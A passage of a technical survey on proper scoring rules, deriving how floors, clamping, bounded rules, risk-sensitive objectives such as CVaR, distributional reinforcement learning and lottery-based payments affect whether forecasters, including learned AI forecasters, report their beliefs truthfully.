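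Clamping the report has a similarly predictable effect. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a study of how to combine many AI judges' verdicts into one probability, Li (2026) proves a lemma for log loss when reports must lie between ε and 1 − ε. The expected loss rises as the report moves away from p, so the best report is p if the range contains it, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to p. The loss can never exceed |log ε|. In the experiments, Li limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 for numerical stability.

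Li's lemma covers a forecaster who must report within the range. If she may report anything and the program clamps her report, all reports from 0 to ε earn the same payments. Someone who believes 0.0005 gains nothing by reporting 0 instead, and the truth is still among her best reports. The clamped log score is therefore still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper, because all beliefs below ε have the same best reports.

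The clamped and floored scores differ by one small amount. If an event that the forecaster called impossible happens, both scores are log ε. If it doesn't happen, the floored score is 0 and the clamped score is log(1 − ε), which is about −0.001 for ε = 0.001. This difference is the only reason a forecaster can gain by reporting false certainty. An engineer who clips the reward for a yes/no question can remove it by adding a ceiling at log(1 − ε) to the floor at log ε, because the two-sided clip gives exactly the clamped score.

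When clamping a forecast with more than two outcomes, the program has to raise any probability below ε to ε and shrink the others in proportion so that the total stays at 1. If this pushes another probability below ε, the program has to repeat the step. The result is the permitted forecast with the highest expected log score, so a truthful report is again among the best.

### A bound on the damage

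How much a floor can tempt a forecaster depends on how much loss it removes. Call R(r) the average amount by which the floor raises the score of report r. For any proper score, the gain from reporting r instead of the belief p is

R(r) − R(p) − D,

where D is what the misreport would cost without the floor. For the two-class Brier loss capped at 1 and a belief of 0.8, the cap removes 0.2 on average from the loss of a certain report and 0.056 from the loss of an honest one, and D is 0.08. The gain from claiming certainty is 0.2 − 0.056 − 0.08 = 0.064, which matches the difference between 0.264 and 0.20.

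In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind for a proposed market in fine-tuned language models. Each seller reports a vector that describes her model's writing style. The platform measures the style by running the model on hidden prompts, then adjusts her payment by a quadratic score that compares the report with the measurement. The score has a floor at −0.2. If R is at most b for the truth and for all reports near it, then none of those reports can beat the truth by more than 2b. A step in the proof supports a tighter limit that counts only the loss removed at the dishonest report.

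The floor hardly matters in that market. An honest seller's score averages 1, and under the default settings measurement noise would have to lower it by four standard deviations to push it below −0.2, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. But under the capped two-class Brier loss, an honest forecaster with a belief of 0.8 hits the cap one time in five.

The bound covers only nearby reports, which matters for probabilities because the tempting report is often 0 or 1. Under the log score, a floor removes an infinite expected loss from a report of 0 whenever the event is possible. The bound then gives no assurance about the report a forecaster would actually choose, so one has to compare the honest report with a certain one directly, as above.

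### The case for bounding a score

Engineers still have good reasons to limit penalties. A training program can't compute an update from a log score of minus infinity, and even a finite score can dominate a batch. A report of one in a million for an event that happens scores −13.8, as much as 46 ordinary answers at −0.3 each. Shen and colleagues add their floor to protect the seller, because the platform's measurement is noisy and an unlucky draw could otherwise give an honest seller a heavy penalty.

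Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the prediction market Polymarket has settled questions wrongly or controversially several times. It also cites an error rate of 1 to 5 percent in an earlier study that settled questions automatically with AI search. Under the log score, a few wrong labels on questions with near-certain answers can outweigh all the other questions in the total score.

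To show that the problem does not depend on having many such questions, Paleka and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each recorded outcome is wrong with probability η. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an average log loss of 0.5 + η. She can lower this loss by clamping her reports to the range from t to 1 − t. The best choice, t = 2η/(1 + 2η), lowers it by 2η − log(1 + 2η), or roughly 2η².

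The improvement is small at realistic error rates. At η = 0.01, the best clamp is at about 0.02 and lowers a loss of 0.51 by 0.0002. At η = 0.05, the best clamp is at 0.09 and lowers a loss of 0.55 by 0.0047. On a leaderboard where forecasters differ by a few thousandths, the more cautious one could still rank higher just because it is more cautious.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that label noise makes scoring rules "not strictly proper". The noise can also be described as changing the event being scored, from the true answer to the recorded one. The log score still has a unique best report, η + (1 − 2η)p, which is the probability that the recorded answer is "yes". Clamping is a rough substitute for that formula. At η = 0.05, using the formula would lower a forecaster's loss by 0.0069, so the best clamp achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction.

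Label noise also reduces the distortion from small floors. If 1 percent of labels are wrong, both recorded answers to any yes/no question have a probability of at least 1 percent, and a learner trained on those records has no reason to report less. A floor of 0.001 only distorts beliefs below 0.27 percent, so it has no effect here. The [−1, 1] range distorts nearly every belief, and no realistic amount of label noise would prevent that.

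### Bounded scores that stay proper

An engineer can avoid this problem by choosing a rule with bounded penalties. Ye and colleagues use the negative Brier score in their main training runs. Its lowest value is −2, so it needs no floor, and they show that it stays strictly proper even for reports of exactly 0 or 1.

The Brier score belongs to a larger set, the beta family, which Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use to grade the probability of success that an AI agent states at each step of a task. In terms of Savage's curve G, a member of the family has

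G″(r) = r^(α−1) × (1 − r)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive numbers that the designer chooses. G″ says how strongly the rule penalizes errors near r. Since it is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, every member is strictly proper. Integrating the earlier formulas for S′(r, 1) and S′(r, 0) gives the payments:

S(r, 1) = −∫ c^(α−1) (1 − c)^β dc, from c = r to 1,

S(r, 0) = −∫ c^α (1 − c)^(β−1) dc, from c = 0 to r.

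With α = β = 1, these penalties are half the quadratic loss, and the worst penalty is 0.5. With α = β = 1/2, the worst penalty is π/2, or about 1.57. As α and β fall toward 0, the penalties approach those of the log score, and the worst penalty grows without limit.

α and β need not be equal. Raghu and colleagues report results for the log score, the Brier score and the member of the family with α = 2 and β = 4. This last rule is most sensitive around a probability of 0.25, and it penalizes a forecaster twice as much for calling a success impossible as for calling a failure impossible. An engineer who worries more about one kind of error can therefore build that preference into the rule and keep it proper, whereas multiplying the score for one outcome would make it improper.

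A designer who uses a bounded rule instead of the log score gives up sensitivity to rare events. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 1 percent chance but reports 0. Under the log score, her expected loss is infinitely larger than if she had reported honestly. Under the Brier score, it is larger by one ten-thousandth of the worst penalty. Under the rule with α = β = 1/2, the difference is about 8.5 ten-thousandths, so that rule penalizes the false report more heavily while still limiting the loss.

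Under any bounded proper rule, a forecaster loses little by reporting 0 for a very unlikely event. If the event has probability p and the worst penalty is M, she loses at most pM on average compared with reporting p, because the false report can only hurt her when the event happens. With a worst penalty of 6.9, as under a log score floored at 0.001, the average loss for a one-in-a-thousand event is at most 0.007 per question. A learner needs many examples of such events before a difference this small can affect its reports.

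## Derivations: risk measures and distributional reinforcement learning

Curved utility functions and clipped scores both change how much a given score is worth to an agent. An agent can also be cautious by leaving the value of each score unchanged and changing how much weight each possible result gets, for instance by judging a policy only by its worst results. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, engineers use objectives like this to train vehicles, robots and other systems that have to avoid disasters.

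*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting game to show why the average can be a poor guide. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 chance of winning. Staking everything on every bet gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but the player finishes with nothing in 74 percent of games.

Researchers call the total reward from one run of a task the return. The usual risk-sensitive objectives replace its average with one of these quantities:

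- **Entropic objective:** −(1/θ) log of the average of exp(−θ × return). This is exponential utility expressed in units of reward, and Howard and Matheson applied it to sequential decisions in 1972.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average return minus λ times its variance, where λ sets the degree of caution. Sobel derived the variance of the return in sequential problems in 1982.
- **CVaR (conditional value at risk):** the average of the worst fraction α of returns. Rockafellar and Uryasev's paper of 2000 is the usual reference. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, and *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) gave ways to train a policy on it, the latter with the game of Tetris as a test.
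- **Distorted expectation:** an average that gives results more or less weight according to their rank from worst to best. Yaari supplied the axioms in 1987. CVaR is the special case that gives no weight to anything above the worst fraction α.

For a single forecast the return is just the score, and the entropic objective gives the reports already derived for exponential utility.

### Mean minus variance

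Under the quadratic score the two possible payments differ by 2r − 1, so the variance of the score is p(1 − p)(2r − 1)². The agent maximizes

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² − λp(1 − p)(2r − 1)².

Setting the slope in r to zero gives

r − 1/2 = (p − 1/2) / (1 + 4λp(1 − p)).

At λ = 1, a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.643. The divisor is largest for beliefs near 0.5 and falls to 1 at certainty, so the agent reports a belief of 0.99 as 0.97. The report always rises with the belief, so someone who knows λ can recover the belief from the report.

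When θ is small, the entropic objective is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, so exponential utility with θ = 2 gave almost the same report as the mean-variance objective, 0.64 for a belief of 0.75.

Variance also counts unexpectedly high rewards as risk. Suppose this agent must choose between a sure 0.75 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and 0.75 otherwise. At λ = 10, the agent values the gamble at 0.72 and rejects it, even though it never pays less than 0.75.

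### The average of the worst cases

Suppose an agent believes an event has probability p > 0.5 and maximizes the CVaR of a symmetric, strictly proper score. If it reports more than 0.5, it scores worse when the event does not happen, which has probability 1 − p. When 1 − p is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of these cases, so CVaR equals the score the agent gets when the event does not happen. The agent maximizes that score by lowering its report to 0.5.

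When 1 − p is smaller than α, bad results fill only part of the worst fraction, and good results fill the rest. The CVaR is

[(1 − p)/α] × S(r, 0) + [1 − (1 − p)/α] × S(r, 1).

This is the ordinary expected score of an agent whose belief is 1 − (1 − p)/α. Because the score is proper, the agent reports that number if it is above 0.5, and otherwise reports 0.5:

r = max(1/2, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

At α = 0.5, CVaR turns a belief of 0.9 into a report of 0.8, and every belief from 0.25 to 0.75 into a report of 0.5. Exponential utility and mean minus variance move the reports for different beliefs closer together, but CVaR gives the same report for half of the scale, so nobody can recover the belief from a report of 0.5, even knowing α.

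Unlike the formula for exponential utility, this one depends on neither the score nor the size of the stakes. The quadratic and log scores therefore give the same reports, and doubling every payment doubles the CVaR of every report, which leaves their order unchanged. Chambers and colleagues proved that paying in small amounts is an effective remedy under exponential utility, but it does not change the reports here.

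Some of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's objectives combine the average with CVaR. An agent that gives equal weight to the average score and to CVaR at α = 0.5 reports a belief of 0.9 as 0.85. The flat stretch shrinks to beliefs between one third and two thirds.

Value at risk (VaR), which finance firms often use, is the score at the boundary of the worst fraction α of outcomes, rather than the average score within that fraction. If 1 − p is at least α, the boundary score is the one for the bad result, and the agent reports 0.5. If 1 − p is smaller than α, the boundary score is the one for the good result, and the agent reports 1. With α = 0.1, the agent reports a belief of 0.85 as 0.5 and a belief of 0.95 as 1.

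### A pessimistic belief

The derivation replaced the agent's belief with a gloomier one, and the same substitution works for a large class of risk measures. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) lists the four conditions that make a risk measure coherent. In terms of scores, they are:

- a gamble that pays at least as much in every case is worth at least as much;
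- adding a sure amount raises the value by that amount;
- doubling the payments doubles the value;
- combining two gambles never adds risk.

CVaR meets all four. VaR fails the last, and mean minus variance fails the first, as the rejected gamble showed.

Any coherent risk measure of a gamble with finitely many outcomes equals the lowest expected score over some fixed set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/α times the agent's own probability. For a yes/no event with α = 0.5, the set contains every probability from 0.8 to 1 if the agent believes 0.9, and every probability from 0.2 to 1 if it believes 0.6.

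Like the people described earlier who judge bets by the worst case, the agent reports the belief in its set at which G is lowest. For a symmetric score, this is the belief nearest to 0.5, which is 0.8 in one case and 0.5 in the other. *Proper Scoring Rules for General Decision Models* (Chambers, 2017) adds that for each belief in the set, some scoring rule makes the agent report it, so an agent with a belief of 0.6 could report 0.2 under one rule and 1 under another.

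Choosing a different scoring rule moves the flat stretch but does not change its length. If G is lowest at probability m, every belief from αm to 1 − α(1 − m) produces the report m, and this interval has length 1 − α for any m.

With more than two outcomes, the agent can also report equal probabilities for outcomes it considers unequally likely. Suppose its beliefs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and α is 0.5. The set allows at most 0.4 for the middle outcome and 0.2 for the least likely one. Under both the quadratic and the log score, the best report is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, although the agent believes the first outcome is 3.5 times as likely as the second.

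### Probability weighting

Economists found the same flat stretch by studying people. In rank-dependent utility, a person gives the better result of a gamble, which has probability p, a decision weight w(p), and gives the worse result the remaining weight. For a pessimist, w(p) is lower than p. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended scoring rules to theories of this kind.

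Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, consider a person whose weights for an event and its complement are both below one half. With weights of 0.45 and 0.40, for example, raising her report slightly above 0.5 wins a little if the event happens and loses the same amount if it doesn't, and she weights the gain at 0.45 and the loss at 0.55. If she lowers the report instead, she weights the gain at 0.40 and the loss at 0.60. She therefore reports 0.5, although she thinks the event more likely than not. Kothiyal and colleagues show that this also holds for every concave utility function. This behavior could explain the surplus of reports of exactly 0.5 in experiments.

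When w(p) is above 0.5 and utility is linear, the person reports w(p) itself. CVaR fits this description with w(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α). A common curve for human behavior is

w(p) = p^η / [p^η + (1 − p)^η]^(1/η),

which overweights small chances and underweights large ones. At η = 0.71, a value fitted to experimental data, everyone with a belief between about 0.44 and 0.56 reports 0.5.

| Belief | Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Weighting curve, η = 0.71 |
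|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The three columns for a belief of 0.9 are almost identical, so a single report says little about which objective produced it.

Another difficulty, described by Kothiyal and colleagues, is that reports under a symmetric rule reveal decision weights only for events that a person considers more likely than their complements. The weight she would give to the less likely event never affects her choice, so an experimenter has to assume something about it.

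### Learning the whole distribution

To maximize CVaR for a given question, a learner needs the distribution of its score, but ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the average. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of the return for each action, using the fact that this return has the same distribution as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

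*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced C51, an agent that learns a probability for each of 51 evenly spaced returns across an assumed range. After 50 million frames, it outperformed a fully trained DQN, a standard agent that learns average returns, on 45 of 57 Atari games. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proved that a sampling version of the method converges.

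*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) trains a network that takes a level τ between 0 and 1 as input and estimates the τ-quantile of the return, which is the value that a fraction τ of returns fall below. The training loss weights underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ, which pushes the output toward that quantile. Averaging the outputs over levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 gives an estimate of the mean return.

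None of this distorts a report by itself. Dabney and colleagues point out that the earlier distributional agents chose their actions only by the mean. For a forecaster with belief p, the mean of the learned distribution is still highest at r = p. The gains on Atari games therefore had to come from something other than a different attitude to risk. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions a more stable learning target as one possibility.

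The distortion enters when the agent chooses actions by something other than the mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this choice as a separate step that converts a learned distribution into a single number. With a quantile network, drawing τ from 0 to α instead of from 0 to 1 turns the average into CVaR. If the agent believes an event has probability 0.9 and α is 0.5, the bad result (the event not happening) occupies the levels below 0.1, so one draw in five lands on it. The agent therefore acts as if the event had probability 0.8, and reports 0.8. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for costs, where the bad tail is the upper one.

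Dabney and colleagues tried several such distortions on six Atari games and judged them by ordinary average score. Two cautious versions clearly improved scores on *Asterix* and *Assault*, though the more cautious one, CVaR with α = 0.1, scored lower on two other games. A risk-seeking version did significantly worse than the risk-neutral agent on three of the six. Dabney and colleagues could not explain why caution helped, but suggested that it may encourage the agent to stay alive longer.

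They also tried the weighting curve from prospect theory, but they applied it to the sampled levels, which roughly reverses its effect. They note that in this form it reduces the influence of the tails. For a belief of 0.9, about 4.5 percent of draws would land on the bad result, so the agent would report about 0.95, whereas a person with the same curve would report 0.79. Adding "human-like" risk preferences to a forecaster this way would sharpen its report at that belief instead of flattening it.

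C51 itself distorts scores in two ways. It treats a return outside its assumed range as the nearest end of that range, which puts a floor under the log score and so gives the agent an incentive to claim false certainty. It also represents a return between two grid values as a mixture of both, which has the right average but too much spread. On a grid from −10 to 10 with a spacing of 0.4, a guaranteed score of 0.75 becomes a mixture of 0.4 and 0.8. This doesn't affect an agent that acts on the mean, but one that judges by the worst tenth of outcomes would value the guaranteed score at only 0.4.

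### One question, a batch or a total

The derivations so far take the worst fraction over the two possible outcomes of a single question. Many training programs cannot measure this because each forecasting question resolves only once. The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR samples a batch of runs and updates the policy only on the worst fraction α. If each run is a different question, the worst fraction reflects differences between questions as well as luck.

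Mead and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes the average of capped returns also maximizes CVaR if the cap equals the best policy's VaR, the return at the upper edge of its worst fraction α of outcomes. For a single question with belief 0.9 and α = 0.5, the cap is 0.96, the quadratic score for a report of 0.8 when the event happens. With this cap, a report above 0.8 gains nothing if the event happens and scores lower if it doesn't.

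In a batch, the same cap on the score applies to every question. The learner reports its belief honestly on hard questions, where even a success scores below the cap, and lowers every more confident report to a common ceiling. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α is 0.8, the ceiling is 0.8, so the learner reports beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8 honestly and reports a belief of 0.99 as 0.8. Applying CVaR at the same level to each question separately would instead leave very confident reports almost unchanged and distort less confident ones. A belief of 0.99 would become 0.9875, and beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 would become 0.5.

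This is because hard questions take up more than their share of the worst fraction. Both outcomes of a hard question count in full, so its forecast isn't distorted. An easy question's failures also count in full, but its successes score too high to do so. Suppose half of a batch consists of coin flips, the other half of events with a probability of 0.95, and α is 0.5. Reporting 0.5 on every question scores 0.75 whatever happens. A higher report on the likely events would put their failures in the worst half but not their successes, which would lower the average there, so the learner reports 0.5 for them too.

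Expected-utility agents don't have this problem because, as Liu and Saona note, they value a payment the same whether they evaluate it in two steps or all at once. An agent with exponential utility therefore gives the same report whether it considers the question alone or as one random draw from a batch.

Applying a risk measure to the sum of several scores creates another problem, because one forecast can hedge another. Suppose an agent maximizes the CVaR of its total quadratic score, with α = 0.5. It has already reported 0.75 for an event, and new evidence then lowers its belief to 0.5. The earlier report will score 0.9375 if the event happens and 0.4375 if it doesn't. A second report of 0.25 would score 0.4375 if the event happens and 0.9375 if it doesn't, guaranteeing a total of 1.375. An honest report of 0.5 would score 0.75 either way, for a total of only 1.1875 if the event doesn't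 happen. The agent therefore reports 0.25, and it would do so for any belief from 0.125 to 0.625.

Exponential utility can also lead to this kind of hedging. With θ = 1, the same agent's second report would be about 0.42. If the events are independent, an agent with either exponential utility or a mean-minus-variance objective has no reason to hedge between them, and it makes each forecast as if it were the only one.

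CVaR distorts reports less when it is applied to the total score from many independent forecasts, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If an agent has the same belief p and gives the same report on n independent questions, a normal approximation to the total score gives a best report of about p − 0.8√(p(1 − p)/n) at α = 0.5. With a hundred questions and a belief of 0.75, the best report is about 0.715, compared with 0.5 when the agent treats each question separately.

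The same choice arises in reinforcement learning whenever a task has several steps. Mead and colleagues use static CVaR, which covers the return of the whole run, and give the policy a running total of past rewards because the best action can depend on it. Dynamic CVaR applies the risk measure at every step to the return still to come, as Dabney and colleagues' agent does. It does not need the running total, but Mead and colleagues warn that it is hard to interpret and can make an agent too cautious or too optimistic. It also does not prevent hedging when an agent states its confidence at several points in a task and all the scores arrive at the end, because the earlier reports are still unscored when the agent makes the next one.

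## Derivations: payments that make truth-telling optimal again

A scorer can correct for an agent's attitude to risk by changing the payments. If she knows the agent's utility function, she can build its inverse into the scoring rule. Otherwise, she can reward the agent with chances of winning a prize instead of with money.

### Paying the inverse of utility

Suppose an agent maximizes the average of u(payment) and S is a proper score. If the scorer pays u⁻¹(S), the agent's utility after each outcome is S, so she maximizes the average of S and reports her belief. Liu and Saona credit this observation to a 2010 paper by Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston. The method requires only that every score be a value that u can take.

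With exponential utility and payments between 0 and 1, utility runs from −1 to −exp(−θ), so the score has to be squeezed into that range first. Let k = 1 − exp(−θ) and pay

s = −(1/θ) log(1 − kS).

The agent's utility is then −exp(−θs) = kS − 1, which increases linearly with S. The payment is 0 when S = 0, 1 when S = 1, and less than S in between.

Suppose θ = 2, so that k is about 0.865, and S is the quadratic score. Under the converted rule, an agent who believes 0.75 and reports it receives about 0.83 if the event happens and 0.24 if it doesn't, instead of 0.94 and 0.44 under the plain quadratic score. Reporting 0.5 pays a sure 0.52 instead of a sure 0.75. The agent preferred to report 0.64 under the plain score, but under the converted rule she values that report as much as a sure 0.59 and the honest one as much as a sure 0.61. The conversion works by cutting the safe payment more than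 it cuts the payment for a correct, confident report.

Liu and Saona show that every rule that makes honesty optimal for an agent with a given θ has this form. Their Theorem 3.1 turns Savage's picture upside down. Plot the average of exp(−θ × payment) against the belief for one fixed report, and the result is again a straight line. The agent wants this average to be as low as possible, so she picks the lowest line, and the lower edge of a collection of straight lines is concave. A rule is therefore proper for this agent exactly when its payments are

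s(r, x) = −(1/θ) log[H(r) + h(r)(x − r)],

where H is a positive concave function and h(r) is the slope of a line that touches H at r and lies on or above it everywhere else. In the worked example, H(r) = 1 − k + kr(1 − r). The theorem holds for any finite number of outcomes, with planes in place of lines.

### When the assumed θ is wrong

The conversion requires the scorer to know θ. The table gives the agent's best report for a belief of 0.75 when the scorer builds payments for θ = 2 but the agent's true θ is different.

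| True θ | Plain quadratic score | Quadratic score converted for θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

For a risk-neutral agent, the converted payments are a convex function of a proper score, so she exaggerates as a risk seeker would. Her error is 0.20, larger than the 0.11 error of an agent with θ = 2 under the ordinary score. The conversion also makes the report worse at θ = 1. A scorer who uses one average θ for a varied group therefore replaces a bias in one direction with errors in both directions. The scorer could instead measure each person's risk attitude, then either convert the payments accordingly or, as many experimenters prefer, pay the ordinary score and correct the reports afterwards.

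### Rules that reward research

A scorer may also want the agent to gather information before reporting. Liu and Saona study an analyst who can pay a cost to see a signal about a project. The analyst knows this cost but the investor does not, and the analyst's payment must always be between 0 and 1. Liu and Saona look for the proper rule that keeps the analyst willing to do the research up to the highest possible cost.

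Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before research, and research moves it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. Under the plain quadratic score, research raises a risk-neutral analyst's average payment from 0.75 to 0.8125, so she will spend at most 0.0625 on it. Under an all-or-nothing rule, which pays 1 if the outcome she called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise, research raises her average payment from 0.5 to 0.75, so she will spend up to 0.25. For an analyst with θ = 2, the limits are 0.083 under the converted quadratic score and 0.24 under the all-or-nothing rule.

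Some risk aversion can strengthen the motive to do research. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the limit rises to 0.263 at θ = 0.69, because research also makes the payment less risky. As θ grows very large, the limit falls to zero, because an extremely cautious analyst considers only the worst payment, which is 0 with or without research.

Liu and Saona prove that there is always a best rule whose function H consists of two straight pieces that meet at the prior, the probability both parties hold before the research. All reports below the prior earn one pair of payments, and all reports above it earn another. These payments depend on the prior and on θ but not on what the research might reveal. For example, with a prior of 0.2 and θ = 2, a report below 0.2 earns 1 if the project fails and 0 if it succeeds, while a report above 0.2 earns 0.52 if the project fails and 1 if it succeeds.

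Converting a rule that is best for a risk-neutral analyst does not always produce these payments. For a prior of 0.2, another such rule pays 0.25 on failure for a low report, 1 on success for a high report, and nothing otherwise. If the research reveals the outcome with certainty, a risk-neutral analyst will spend up to 0.2 on it under either rule. After conversion for θ = 2, the limit is 0.41 under the first rule and 0.12 under the second. The second limit is lower because an informed analyst still risks a small payment if the project fails, whereas the first rule guarantees her 1.

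The drawback of motivating research this strongly is that the investor learns only which side of the prior the analyst's belief lies on. Liu and Saona leave open how well a strictly proper rule could do.

### Why fixed payments cannot work for everyone

Healy's slides use a short menu to show the difficulty. A person chooses between $100 if an event happens, $100 if it doesn't, and a sure $75. If she is risk-neutral, she takes the sure payment when her belief is between 0.25 and 0.75. With exponential utility and θ = 2 per $100, she takes it for any belief between about 0.10 and 0.90, while a risk seeker with θ = −1 takes it only between 0.35 and 0.65. Without the sure payment, everyone switches between the two bets at a belief of 0.5, because both offer the same $100.

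This two-way split is the limit described earlier for fixed payment rules that work for every positive θ. Liu and Saona prove it in their Theorem 3.3, starting with an agent so risk averse that she cares only about the smaller of the two payments attached to a report. The smaller payment must be the same for all reports between 0 and 1, because otherwise she would choose the report with the largest one, whatever her belief. Any two reports that pay this minimum when the event doesn't happen must also pay the same amount when it does, or everyone would choose the one that pays more. The same holds for reports that pay the minimum when the event happens, so at most two different pairs of payments remain. The two higher payments must then be equal for honest reporting to be optimal on either side of 0.5.

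In an earlier and broader result, summarized by Liu and Saona, Lambert (2011) also found that fixed payments can generally show only which outcome an agent thinks likelier, for many kinds of agents who hold definite probabilities. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, find a similar limit for arbitrary utility functions. Under a strictly proper rule, at most one report pays the same amount whichever outcome occurs. For any other report, some utility function has different slopes at the two payments, so the first-order condition for honesty fails. They explain that the scorer sees only the outcome but doesn't know either the agent's belief or the agent's utility function.

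### Paying in chances

The limit applies only to fixed payments. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, give a simple random alternative. For the probability of a yes/no event it works like this:

1. The agent reports r.
2. The scorer observes the outcome x and computes the loss (r − x)².
3. The scorer draws a number K, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that has nothing to do with the event or the report.
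4. The agent wins a fixed prize if her loss is below K, and nothing otherwise.

A loss of 0.3 is below K with probability 0.7, and in general the chance of winning after the outcome is one minus the loss, which is the quadratic score S(r, x). Before the outcome, the agent's overall chance of winning is

c = p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0).

Only two results are possible, the prize or nothing, so her expected utility is

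u(0) + c × [u(prize) − u(0)].

The term in brackets is positive, and her report cannot change it. She therefore does best by making c as large as possible, whatever the shape of u. Because the quadratic score is proper, she does that by reporting p. An agent with a belief of 0.75 wins with probability 0.8125 if she reports it honestly and 0.75 if she reports 0.5. If the score were paid in money, she might prefer to report 0.5 because it is safer. Here, reporting 0.5 is still a gamble on the same prize, with a lower chance of winning.

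In 1961, C. A. B. Smith suggested paying in lottery tickets. He said he had adapted the idea from Savage's 1954 book, though Savage credited it to Smith in 1971. Roth and Malouf first used such tickets to induce risk neutrality in an experiment in 1979. Allen published a version for probabilities in 1987 that relied on a more complicated random draw, and McKelvey and Page used a randomized quadratic score in an experiment in 1990. Schlag and van der Weele, and independently Hossain and Okui, worked out general versions. The 2013 journal version of Hossain and Okui's paper is the usual reference for what is now called the binarized rule.

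Both papers extend the method beyond probabilities. Hossain and Okui allow any loss function, so squared error elicits a person's mean for an uncertain quantity and absolute error elicits their median. Schlag and van der Weele elicit a variance using two independent draws of the quantity. Half the squared difference between the draws equals the variance on average, so they ask people to report its mean.

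The loss must have an upper limit, and the scorer must draw K from a range that covers it. Otherwise every loss beyond the range has no chance of winning, and the lottery pays according to a floored score. The log score has no lower limit, so, as Healy notes, it can't be scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the scorer still uses it and draws K between 0 and 6.9, the agent's chance of winning follows the log score floored at 0.001, and she does best to report any belief below 0.27 percent as 0. Hossain and Okui show that a quadratic loss without an upper limit still makes it optimal to report the mean if the quantity has a symmetric distribution with thin tails and the range for K is wide enough.

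Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, state the principle for any bounded proper score and apply it to Prelec's "truth serum". In that game, several people answer a question whose answer can't be checked, such as whether Picasso was the best painter of the 20th century, and each also predicts how the others will answer. Prelec chose the payoffs so that if everyone else answers honestly, each person does best to answer honestly too. Sandroni and Shmaya replace each person's payoff with a chance of winning her own prize, which keeps honesty an equilibrium whatever the players' attitudes to risk. Prelec's payoffs are logarithmic and therefore unbounded, so they must first be replaced with a bounded score such as the quadratic.

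### Karni's matching mechanism

Karni published a different lottery in 2009. Grether had described the same mechanism in 1981, and it resembles a 1964 method by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak for finding the price at which a person would sell something. The agent reports r, and the scorer draws z uniformly at random between 0 and 1. When z is at most r, the agent wins the prize if the event happens. When z is above r, the agent wins the prize with probability z, whether or not the event happens.

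With belief p, her chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r²)/2.

The probability of winning has slope p − r in the report r, so it is highest when r equals the belief p. At a belief of 0.75, reporting 0.75 gives a 0.781 probability of winning, and reporting 0.65 gives 0.776.

Honesty is best for each value of z separately, so the calculation is hardly necessary. An agent who believes the event has probability 0.75 would rather bet on it than accept a 70 percent lottery, but would prefer an 80 percent lottery to the bet. Reporting 0.75 gives her the better option in both cases. If she reports 0.65 and z is 0.70, she gets the lottery when she would have preferred the bet. Healy presents the mechanism as a list of 100 rows, each offering a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated probability, with one row drawn at random for payment. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice*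 recommends this presentation to experimenters who find the auction version hard to explain.

Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, shows why the lottery is essential. The mechanism in that paper asks a banking expert for, for example, the median of her beliefs about a default rate. If the scorer replaces the lottery with its average value in money, honesty is optimal only for a risk-neutral expert. The same change would ruin Karni's mechanism for probabilities. An agent with θ = 2 and a belief of 0.75 would compare a bet on the event with a sure payment of z times the prize. She would switch to the sure payment at z = 0.52, so she would report 0.52.

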